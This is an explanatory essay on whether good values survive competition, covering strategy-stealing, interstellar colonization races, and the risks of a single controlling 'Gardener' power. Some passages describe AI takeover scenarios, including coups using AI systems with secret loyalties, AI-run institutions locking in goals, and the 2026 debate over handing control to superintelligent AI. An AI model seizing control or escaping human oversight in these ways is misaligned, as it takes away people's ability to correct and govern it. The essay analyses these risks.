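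What an agent values is separate from the work that serves those values, so agents that care about more than getting ahead may not be at a disadvantage, even though they spend some of their time on things like music. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard has to be strong and alert, but the parents don't. Carlsmith has no doubt that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but an AI that works for people might still earn as much as one that works only to enlarge itself.

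### Stealing a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano named the hope that good values can survive open competition. If good agents can copy whatever a ruthless agent does, their values don't inherently put them at a disadvantage.

The name comes from a proof in the mathematics of games that the second player at tic-tac-toe has no strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow it. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible.

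Christiano makes a similar argument about a world in which hostile AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. If the people form 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group does exactly what the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI. People as a whole would therefore keep their 99%, and would differ from the AI only in how they used their influence.

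This argument is about shares of a fixed prize, and it can fail if the players can destroy the prize. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a small game between A and B. Whoever holds a button can press it, pass it on or surrender. Pressing it gives that player a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both players lose. A goes first, and if both pass, they have equal chances of winning. Each player values their own victory at 3 and a joint loss at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0.

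If B gets the button, B will press it, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once. The players have the same powers, and A could copy any move B makes. A loses only because A would rather see a rival win than risk ruin for everyone. Good agents who prefer a mediocre future to none would often be in the same position against a reckless opponent.

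In an exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai objected that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI which defers to its owners will take on their mistakes. Christiano answered that the owners need not choose the strategy. They could ask their AI to gather influence that they can use later for any purpose, and to make sure they stay in control of it. This answer is reasonable if the owners can trust an AI whose plans they don't understand. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

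### Paying now or paying later

A group with good values can spend resources on them while it grows or wait until it has finished growing. The table gives an invented example of each, in which two groups start with equal resources. In the first, one group spends a little on its values every year and so always grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly than its rival. In the second, it grows as fast as its rival until nothing remains to claim, and only then starts spending on its values.

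| Years | Share of a group that spends as it grows | Share of a group that waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 47.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 50% |

The middle column shows the future that Bostrom and Alexander fear, in which even a tiny handicap is eventually fatal. But nothing can grow by a steady percentage for long enough to make that happen. At 1% a year, one kilogram of machinery would outweigh the Milky Way within 10,000 years, and in that time even light would cross only about a tenth of the galaxy.

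How much a slower-growing group loses depends on how many times the groups can double before they run out of room, however long that takes. Going from a kilogram of machinery to the mass of the Sun takes about 100 doublings. A group that grew at 9.9% a year while its rival grew at 10% would complete 99 doublings in the same time and end up with a third of the total instead of half. If it grew at 9%, it would complete only about 90 and end up with a tenth of a percent. So while growth lasts, a group can keep a substantial share only if its handicap is small.

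### Spreading happiness to the stars

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a civilization spreading through space could do almost exactly what the right-hand column shows, though this may seem unrealistic because people rarely save for centuries.

Shulman imagines two civilizations that begin to expand from neighboring stars at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that fly to a star, build copies of themselves from whatever they find there and send the copies onward. The Eudaimonians' probes carry one extra instruction, to start creating good lives once the expansion is over.

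Any such probe needs an AI, star charts and a vast library of technical knowledge. Shulman suggests that the instruction might add only a billionth to this data, and might slow the probe by only a trillionth, since most of its mass would be engines, fuel and shielding. After 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller difference than bad luck with meteorites would make.

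The argument works only because the race has an end. If stars went on forever in all directions, even a trillionth would eventually be too much. But the universe is expanding so fast that nothing sent from here could ever reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away, a figure that Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg uses in *Space races* (2018).

Simple geometry shows roughly how small the handicap has to be. Suppose that the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, that their probes fly in straight lines, that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and, for simplicity, that space does not expand during the race. The slower civilization then gets only the stars within a sphere that begins midway between the two homes and extends outward on its own side.

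| Slower by one part in | Diameter of the sphere | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 light-years | Practically none |
| 1 million | 10 million light-years | Practically none |
| 1 billion | 10 billion light-years | 3% |
| 10 billion | 100 billion light-years | 44% |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion light-years | Almost 50% |

Shulman's conclusion holds if the handicap really is about a trillionth. It would fail if the handicap were a millionth, even though that would hardly matter in any race on Earth. The Eudaimonians can carry the weight of their instruction and still compete, but not if they stop for even a few days in every century.

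Hanson commented on the post that the plan could work for colonists patient enough to race as hard as everyone else and use only places too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Another reader asked why anyone would pay for probes that make strangers happy when probes that only copy themselves would be cheaper. Shulman answered that launching the first ones would take an enormous joint effort, and that few people would rally around a project to create Locusts. That seems right about a public project, but it's less reassuring about a small group that owns enough machines to launch probes without asking anyone.

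### Handicaps that patience does not remove

The Eudaimonians give up almost nothing during the race. Carlsmith lists several ways good agents might have to give up more, and postponing their spending would not help with most of them.

Locust-like values are the hardest case. If burning a whole galaxy gets a locust to the next one slightly sooner, good agents who copy the strategy will have no galaxies left to use. Shulman replies that both sides would burn some resources early on, when a small gain in speed can secure many more stars. As the universe filled up, the Eudaimonians would have less and less reason to burn resources for speed, and none at the last stars they reached.

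Good agents may also refuse to lie, steal or break promises, while their rivals do all three. The most effective way to gain power may involve tyranny or mass suffering, and good agents who copied it would defeat the purpose of winning. People sometimes reply that free societies have outperformed dictatorships, but Carlsmith points out that this record covers about a century and is very little evidence about all the ways a society could organize itself.

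Some good agents have dependants to protect, which gives them more weak points than a rival with nobody to look after. Human beings, for example, need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures. Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion than others, regardless of their merits.

Agents who stop to think may lose to agents who don't. If two civilizations have equally fast probes and one delays its launch for longer than light takes to travel between their homes, the other will reach every unclaimed star first. A delay can still be worthwhile if it leads to faster probes. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for waiting a year. A civilization could therefore pause for research that also made its probes faster without falling behind, but if it spent a century debating ethics, it might lose nearly everything it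 could have claimed.

Carlsmith admits that the list is slightly unfair, because a critic can invent whatever rival would be hardest to beat. Bad agents can have scruples and dependants too. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The assumption fails in practice only if an actual rival has the advantage and lacks the weaknesses.

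Selection might still favor agents who have come to want power for its own sake because, unlike an agent who wants power in order to make art, they have no reason to stop gathering it at some point. Carlsmith therefore expects competition to push agents of every kind a little closer to the locusts. He concludes that the best futures probably require somebody to keep locust-like agents from arising or growing strong, despite the dangers of that much control.

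### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) works out the consequences of competitive pressure among colonists who send "seeds" from star to star. Whoever lands first gets the star, because nobody can enforce a claim to a star no one has reached. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists differ in their habits and pass those habits on to their descendants.

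Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, founding ten new colonies. If it had launched fewer seeds sooner, or sent them faster and lost more on the way, it might have founded only three colonies, but they would have been farther ahead. Families of colonies that make this trade reach the fresh stars first, until other families overtake them in the same way. The process stops only when nobody has growth left to trade for speed. At that point, each colony has one surviving seed on average, whether it launched ten or ten trillion.

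Colonists at this frontier would spend nothing on comfort and neglect the places they were about to leave. Those who fell behind would inherit the same preferences, so they would use up whatever they had trying to catch up. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He suggests that such a fire might already have passed our part of the galaxy, which would explain why astronomers see so many unused stars and no aliens.

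Shulman's Eudaimonians would keep up at the frontier by behaving like everyone else, and would start to differ only behind it, where most of the colonized universe would eventually lie. But the model largely leaves out the resources needed to defend a settled star, so it doesn't show whether they could hold the territory there.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) added an assumption about defense that made the predicted outcome much less desolate. If crossing interstellar space takes so many resources that an invasion would use up more than a developed star is worth, the first settlers can keep their star indefinitely. A frontier colony could occasionally leave a few settlers behind with hardly any loss of speed. They could develop their own star and then settle its abandoned neighbors, changing the region "from dead and empty to lively and full."

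Competition would only weakly discourage frontier colonists from leaving settlers behind. The character of most of the universe would depend on what kind of settlers they happened to leave behind, and selection would barely affect that. Hanson's model allows these settlers to be good, though he doesn't say they would be. He gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now, and regards that as ambitious.

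### Whether settlers can keep what they reach

Sandberg also assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled star, because a civilization able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. The invader would spend resources on the voyage and gain nothing. This threat would deter a paperclip maker but, as Sandberg notes, not an invader who wanted something other than the resources, such as the defenders' deaths.

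His calculations also suggest that burning galaxies is unnecessary. The matter in one solar system, converted entirely to energy and probes, could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. Collisions with dust and gas become more dangerous at higher speeds, so extra fuel soon gives little advantage. If good agents can match the locusts' speed by using a tiny fraction of what they will eventually reach, they can follow Shulman's plan and still have nearly everything left.

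Sandberg's probes also make long journeys with few stops, whereas Hanson's colonists make many short ones. Fewer stops mean fewer generations, which gives selection less time to change values. Which picture is more accurate depends on engineering that nobody can test yet.

Sandberg still sees a danger of waste. Two rivals who had both reached top speed might launch enormous numbers of extra probes, like people buying up lottery tickets. He also thinks resources could be up to 10<sup>30</sup> times more useful in the far future than now, so an early conflict that forced everyone to use them quickly could destroy most of their value. Colonists would need to agree on rules before they lost contact.

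A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources first can defend them easily, because attackers have to come so far. On that view, letting locusts do as they like would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. The 20% figure in effect assumes that locusts take almost nothing if defense is easy and almost everything if it isn't. Another commenter complained that the estimate came with no supporting argument.

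The same commenter later gave some reasons and some doubts. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge a missile, which would make them hard to protect. The commenter also thought it about 40% likely that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In that case, one small group with terrible values might ruin the universe without conquering any of it, and good agents would lose even if they had matched every rival's growth.

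The argument that defense is easy depends mostly on distance, which does not protect people who share a planet. Two countries or companies on Earth can reach each other's computers in a fraction of a second. Good agents would have to get through this stage with their resources intact before distance could protect them.

### Values that came from competition

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a December 2025 talk, posted online the following month, that competition can produce good values. This is almost the opposite of the view presented so far, which treats competition only as a threat to them. Our ancestors lived under harsh Malthusian competition, which produced creatures who love their friends and enjoy playing. If competition always destroyed such traits, we wouldn't have them.

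Like Hanson, Millidge thinks these feelings exist because they are useful. Affection helps an animal win allies, and play helps it learn. Anger and envy make members of a group punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Human cultures then turned these feelings into general ideas such as justice and charity, which help large numbers of strangers work together.

Millidge is therefore skeptical of the spare resources that Alexander prized. A species under no pressure can drift in any direction, and most directions are worse. People may enjoy their values during the "dream time", but those values didn't originate then.

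Competition also tends to produce variety. Plankton have competed for sunlight in the same oceans for hundreds of millions of years, yet no single type has replaced the others. Millidge's main explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common.

For example, suppose one type of plankton would grow by 4% a year and another by 3% if nothing attacked them. Viruses adapt to whatever is common, so each type's annual growth falls by 5 percentage points times its share of the population. When the first type makes up 90%, it shrinks by 0.5% a year while the second grows by 2.5%. The mixture settles at 60% and 40%, where both grow by 1%. The first type's advantage disappears as it spreads, whereas the firms without choirs took over because their advantage stayed the same however many of them there were. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker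 parties join forces against whoever is about to take control.

Millidge does not expect cooperation to evolve everywhere. It needs agents of roughly similar power who can gain more by trading than by fighting. They have to deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated, and communicate well. (*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) adds models in which cooperation and fairness evolve when each further unit of a resource is worth less than the last, which makes sharing cheap for those who have plenty.)

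Millidge's most surprising condition is limited computation. People follow rules like "don't steal" partly because they can't work out, every time, whether a theft would benefit them. A mind that could do so wouldn't need the rule. It might still never steal, but only because it calculated each time that theft wouldn't benefit it.

Millidge acknowledges that AI systems might not meet several of these conditions. One system might become far more powerful than the rest, although it would need much more power to surpass all of them combined than to surpass any one of them. Two AIs might merge their goals instead of trading. Values that exist to prevent cheating could disappear if perfect monitoring made cheating impossible.

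### What the critics said

Readers on LessWrong raised several objections. One reader distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is useful. People give up a habit as soon as it stops being useful, as when they switch to a better kind of calendar, and a clever AI could treat its allies the same way. Competition might therefore preserve cooperation between AIs for as long as it was useful, without producing friendship. The same reader pointed out that an AI that acquires more chips can run copies of itself on them, so it may not need partners.

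Others asked who would belong to the cooperating group. Companies keep their promises and protect their reputations, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Humans cooperate on a vast scale, yet this has done little for other animals. One reader also doubted that competition would lead back to anything like human feelings. Evolution could have solved the problems of social life in many ways, and another species might have ended up with very different instincts from ours, just as crabs and mice ended up with very different legs.

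These objections leave Millidge's account of the past mostly intact. Competition did produce love and play, at least in some animals, and anyone who thinks it can only destroy them has to explain that. But the objections greatly weaken the case for relying on competition in the future. Millidge's account requires competitors to have similar power, and biological humans would not meet that condition in a world of superintelligent machines. Frequency-dependent selection wouldn't help much either, because it preserves variety but doesn't tend to preserve the varieties that people value.

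Even a world of locusts might not be entirely worthless. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to build spaceships and outthink their rivals, so they would be extremely intelligent and would keep learning. They would also be conscious, if any mind that understands itself well enough is conscious. He is less confident that they would feel pleasure, and even less confident that they would be kind to the weak. He thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough for nobody to simply let it happen.

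### Whether selection would stop working on values

Bostrom's fear and Millidge's hope both assume that competition will keep shaping what agents want, but it may not. Today a person who loves leisure usually earns less than one who loves work, so values affect success. But an agent with enough foresight and self-control can pursue any goal by gathering power first. If every agent does this equally well, they will all behave alike during the competition, whatever they want. Selection acts only on behavior, so it would not favor some values over others. The mix of values that existed when agents became this capable would then stay roughly the same, locked in without anyone imposing it.

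Many people who write about advanced AI expect competition between values to end. A writer on LessWrong gives at least a 30% chance that they are wrong and that values will go on competing indefinitely. The writer argues that an agent happy to see any successor flourish can expand sooner than one that cares what its successors want, because the second agent has to check each new design before giving it power. In the same way, countries have founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies spread the founding country's language and customs much further than it could have done itself.

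The writer adds that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe. If so, selection favors agents that are moderately attached to their own values.

Even a small delay could matter. If checking the values of each new colony added one year to every century of expansion, a careful civilization would be 1% slower than a careless one and, on the earlier figures, would get practically nothing.

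Shulman would answer that computers can correct copying errors using almost no extra resources. But as Bostrom pointed out, minds can also change as they learn or gain new abilities. An exact copy of the old goals might not make sense to a mind that now understood the world in completely different terms.

The LessWrong writer finds some consolation in this, because an AI that wanted only paperclips would also have to make sure its successors wanted them. Continuing competition would therefore tend to eliminate fanatics of every kind. The universe might fill with something like an alien species whose values changed as ours have. The writer guesses that such a future would be about a tenth as good as one humans controlled.

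### How growth, defense and copying decide the matter

The most important factor is probably how accurately agents can copy their goals. A plan to save resources for later works only if the agents who eventually use them still want what their ancestors wanted, perhaps billions of years and many redesigns afterward. If copying goals exactly takes almost no resources, good agents can keep up with nearly any rival. Otherwise, a universe full of their descendants may contain nothing the original agents would have cared about.

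How long good agents have to keep competing depends on how easily they can defend themselves. If settlers can defend a star with a small part of the resources it yields, they can stop competing whenever they like and use the rest for what they value. Otherwise they must match the weapons of every neighbor forever, including neighbors who enjoy building weapons, and may never have resources left for anything else.

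How large a handicap agents with good values can survive depends on how much growth is possible. If they double their resources a hundred times before running out of room, they can survive being 1% slower than their rivals, but in a race across the reachable universe they may not survive being a millionth slower. An endless race would eliminate anyone with a handicap, but physics seems to rule out an endless race.

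Bostrom and Alexander are therefore wrong to treat every departure from ruthlessness as fatal. Whether serious departures are fatal depends on facts nobody knows yet. Even if those facts all turn out to be favorable, copying a rival's strategy only preserves the share that good agents start with. Good agents whose rivals have already reduced them to 1% would finish with 1%, even if they matched every later move perfectly.

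## The risks of giving one power control for good

Good agents who start with a small share, or who refuse to copy their rivals' worst methods, may still need a Gardener to protect them. But the Gardener could turn out to be a tyrant, or it could mean well but have slightly wrong values or make a mistake that nobody can undo. Some critics think people who want this much control deserve suspicion whatever their reasons.

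### Tyrants and the people they need

Most tyrannies end, and the economist Bryan Caplan asked why in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. War destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China changed from within after Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical successors took over. The existence of freer countries helped, because Soviet leaders and citizens could see how much richer the West had become.

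Caplan feared that technology could remove both weaknesses. A dictator who didn't age would need no successor, and personality tests could identify disloyal officials before anyone promoted them. A world government would have no richer neighbors. He guessed there was about a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand more.

A machine ruler would be even harder to remove, because it might not need helpers. The objection to Alexander's ideal monarch was that every king depends on generals and officials and has to keep them happy. That dependence corrupts kings but also limits them. For example, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled his capital in December 1989 within hours of his army changing sides.

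Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. If he needs the support of 500 officers, he can give each of them $2 million. If he needs 10 million voters, he can give each only $100, so he can please them better with schools and roads that they all use. A ruler who needs nobody can spend the whole billion on anything. Incentives no longer help to predict what such a ruler will do, because that depends only on what the ruler wants.

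A machine would not be in this position at first. The people who run power stations and chip factories could refuse to cooperate until robots can replace them. The machine's own copies might also turn into something like a royal court if they learned different things and developed different goals.

A more immediate danger is that a person could use AI to rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts, or a company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to plan a coup. Any of these would give a ruler with ordinary human vanity and fear an army that would never defect.

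Alexander could reply that fear makes many tyrants as cruel as they are. Stalin killed people he saw as possible rivals, and a ruler without rivals would not have that reason to kill. He could add that refusing to build a Gardener does not prevent tyranny, since one of the competing companies or states might seize power anyway. Both points are fair, but security removes only one motive for cruelty, so a ruler that needs nobody is safe for others only if its values are good.

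### Values that are almost right

Carlsmith's essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (2024) is partly about how good the controlling power's values have to be. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. A machine that wanted everything people want except variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in a pleasant simulation. Yudkowsky thinks either future would be almost worthless.

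The general argument is that a slightly wrong goal may match the right one in ordinary cases, but a very powerful optimizer would go far beyond ordinary cases. Alexander has compared this to the trains around San Francisco. It doesn't matter which line you take between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, under nearly every moral system, people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. In Alexander's examples of moral systems taken to the limit, utilitarianism would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean everyone sitting in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise.

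Carlsmith points out that this argument counts against people too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard they are hardly better than a machine that makes paperclips. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want only to prevent suffering. They might support the same charities today, but with unlimited power the first group would seek universal bliss and the second an empty universe. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust only themselves, and should stop trusting even themselves after reading a book or falling in love, since either could change their values.

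Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a future much better than paperclips. But he asks what protects humans from the argument, and whether the same thing might protect some AI systems.

Alexander doesn't discuss a difficulty this raises for his argument. If value is this fragile, hardly any Gardener would be good, not even one that faithfully served its builders. If value is less fragile, a slightly wrong Gardener might be fine, but so might some of the futures he wants the Gardener to prevent.

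The best way to reduce this risk is to give the Gardener less to do, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky both allowed. If it only stopped anyone else from taking over, a small error in its rules would not push the whole universe toward an extreme. The researcher Katja Grace has also observed that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific. Leaving out boredom altogether is a different sort of mistake from getting every value slightly wrong. Still, even a limited Gardener would have to decide which minds are conscious and which are dangerous, and an error about either could be enormous.

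### Errors that nobody can undo

Human institutions rarely keep their original purposes for long. The founders die, their successors reinterpret the rules, and rivals or rebels replace institutions that fail. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions run by advanced AI could avoid all of these changes.

First, the institution has to remember what it is for. A computer can store a detailed description of its goals, or a complete copy of an AI system that has those goals, in many places at once. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of damage each year. A single copy would probably not last a million years. With three copies, and a yearly check that repairs any copy that differs from the other two, an error gets through only if accidents damage two copies in the same year. The chance of that in a million years is about three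 in a million. With seven copies, the chance of losing the majority stays below one in ten billion even over a trillion years. (These figures assume that the accidents are independent, which sabotage would not be.)

Next, someone has to apply the goals to cases the founders never imagined. Judges argue about what a constitution's drafters meant, but an AI institution could restart a stored copy of the original system and ask it. It could also staff itself with systems that share its goals and check them regularly to guard against mutiny. Spreading its computers over great distances would protect it from natural disasters.

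Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It would need enough power to defeat its rivals, which it might get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They claim only that this would be possible, and they note that the goals could be good ones, such as protecting a variety of ways of life.

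Hanson, who opposes world government, argues that old companies, software and empires tend to decay because they accumulate complications that make them harder to change. In his view, the world stays healthy because younger rivals replace them. A world government would decay too, but nothing could replace it. Hanson also suspects that it would forbid anyone to settle other stars, since colonists could escape its control.

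Hanson's argument that a Gardener will eventually fail at its job draws on human organizations, and a machine that can restore itself from a perfect copy might not decay as they do. But if Finnveden and his colleagues are right, such a machine would go on making its original mistakes. Bostrom's worry that a bad singleton would face no pressure to reform applies whether or not the Gardener decays.

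The natural remedy is to let people correct the Gardener, but whoever can correct it has the final say, and people would compete for that position as they now compete to control governments. Requiring the consent of two thirds of humanity would make it harder for a faction to take over, but would also let just over a third block the correction of a real error. A Gardener whose goals included giving up control after fifty years would avoid this struggle, but the competition it was supposed to end might then start again.

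Lock-in may not require a single ruler. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that other events this century could also have permanent effects, and discusses the design of AI systems and the settlement of space. Companies could also start lock-in without deciding to, by letting AI systems take over the development of their successors. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety group Apollo Research has warned about this and wants companies to tell the government how much of the work they have automated. Competition can therefore produce permanent mistakes too, so permanence counts against a Gardener only to the extent that a world without one would stay easier to correct.

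### Whether the wish for control is suspect

Carlsmith uses the Chinese terms yang, for active control, and yin, for a willingness to let things be. He thinks Alexander seems torn between them for most of the Moloch essay, but by the end "will risk Stalin, at least substantially." Yudkowsky has a similar plan, in which AI is used for a "pivotal act" that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is burning all the world's advanced computer chips. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a rough guide to the power required, and Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

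People have learned to be wary of such plans because those who seek power often like status and money for their own sake, and because planners who tried to design a perfect city or manage a whole economy have done great damage. Transhumanists can answer that these planners, including the communists Carlsmith mentions, failed because they were ignorant and weak, which a superintelligence would not be.

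Carlsmith's deeper worry is about a view that treats every agent as simply a set of values with some amount of power. On this view, any sufficiently capable agent will want to rule the universe, and the only thing wrong with a paperclip-making AI that tries to do so is that it wants paperclips. People who hold this view can't condemn the AI for seizing control, because they hope to do the same with better values. Carlsmith thinks they risk losing sight of pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances, which developed partly in response to people who were sure of their own good intentions.

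Goertzel sees an elitist tendency in both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and says it leads toward the view that a small group should perhaps develop advanced AI in secret.

Hanson objects that people who fear AI because its values would differ from ours should notice that our descendants' values will differ too. Someone from a thousand years ago would have found much of modern life appalling. If people then had been able to fix the values of everyone who came after them, most of us would resent it. Hanson sees much of the fear of AI as a wish for the same kind of control over the future.

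Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible, but he thinks Hanson has identified something that should make people uncomfortable. Unlike AIs, our descendants will at least have human bodies and brains and grow up among people, unless technology changes that too.

The best answer to these suspicions is that leaving things alone is also a decision. If competition does destroy what people value, that is true even if the people who say so have unattractive motives. People needed power to cure diseases and defeat the Nazis. Carlsmith himself says that accepting power gained legitimately and without ethical problems is very different from trying to become a dictator. But suspicion is still useful when judging who would end up in charge, since the people who most want to build a Gardener are the most likely to do it.

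In the dialogue about Mot, Carl gives another reason to distrust the plan. He starts by blaming Mot for all the suffering caused by a lack of technology. His friend Allen objects that no single force holds technology back, since inventing things is just hard. Carl agrees, and says the same is true of cooperation. He thinks Alexander looks for an enemy to kill instead of a skill to develop because he assumes that people can cooperate only by putting somebody in charge.

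Carl's example is the limited liability company, which lets strangers invest together without risking everything they own. He thinks it did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine, and somebody had to invent it. Even with a good design, people have to build trust, agree on standards, fix problems and guard against takeover. Fascism is named after a bundle of sticks that are stronger together, and both fascist and communist despots rose to power by praising unity.

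One reader replied that failures to cooperate deserve special attention because how people cooperate determines which technologies they build. Carl is right that a ruler is only one of many ways to cooperate. But another way, the limited liability company, helps people who would all gain by working together and doesn't protect them from an agent that would rather win alone.

### How likely a good Gardener has to be

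None of these objections shows that a Gardener would be worse than open competition. To compare the two, suppose a good Gardener is worth 1, a bad one 0, and open competition some fraction c. If p is the chance that the Gardener turns out good, its expected value is p, so a Gardener is the better choice only if p is greater than c.

If c is 0.8, as in the estimate that competition would lose about 20% of the future's value, a Gardener needs more than an 80% chance of being good. Few people who work on the problem are that confident. If c is 0.05, a 6% chance is enough. Alexander is willing to risk a ruler like Stalin because he expects competition to destroy nearly everything, which leaves him little to lose.

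But a bad Gardener might be worse than nothing. Caplan suggested that endless totalitarianism could be worse than extinction, and a ruler that could keep its victims alive might make them suffer indefinitely. If a bad Gardener is worth −b, the expected value of a Gardener is p − (1 − p)b, and p has to exceed (c + b) / (1 + b).

| Value of a bad Gardener | Chance needed if c = 0.8 | Chance needed if c = 0.05 |
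|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% |
| −0.1 | 82% | 14% |
| −1 | 90% | 53% |
| −10 | 98% | 91% |

The right-hand column changes most. Someone who despairs of competition would accept a Gardener with a 6% chance of being good if the worst outcome were an empty universe. If a bad Gardener could do as much harm as a good one could do good, they would want a better than even chance that it would be good. If the harm could be ten times as great as the good, they would want a chance of over 91%.

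Competition could also lead to something worse than an empty universe, such as one full of miserable workers. If that would be just as bad as a bad Gardener, any chance of a good Gardener is worth taking.

Trying to create a Gardener could itself start a war that destroys everything. Suppose the chance of this is 20%. If c is 0.8, the attempt would break even only if the Gardener were certain to be good. If c is 0.05, the chance of a good Gardener needed to break even rises only from 5% to about 6%.

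Waiting can be better than appointing the Gardener now or rejecting it outright, because a society can appoint a permanent ruler later but can't dismiss one. Suppose p is 50% and c is 0.3. Appointing the Gardener now is worth 0.5. If people could first find out whether it was good, they would appoint a good one and reject a bad one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the delay loses more than 0.15. Alexander's best answer would be that the delay could lose everything, because somebody else's system might take over in the meantime.

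Nobody knows p or c well enough to settle the matter this way. Also, p should be estimated for the Gardener people would actually build, probably in a hurry and with rivals close behind, and it may be far lower than for the one Alexander imagines. The comparison leaves out shared control by treaty, which might be better than either option.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 the companies that build AI were publicly arguing about a version of the same question. Critics call the belief that humanity should give control of its future to a superintelligent AI "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected such a handover. The employee didn't prefer it, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying.

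Alexander defended the idea again in a 2026 essay that Teslo quotes. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He would simply ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In the comparison above, he assumes that p is already close to 1. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish this. Another blogger, who considers Alexander a role model as a writer, responded with *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), subtitled "No man is a singleton".

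In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he described this consensus as a shared intuition about what will happen rather than a belief that it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November, noting that the views were Ball's own.

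In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that, according to unnamed sources, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson answered that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

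Mills also listed some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged it made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values.

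Executives at other companies took the opposing view without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reported that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

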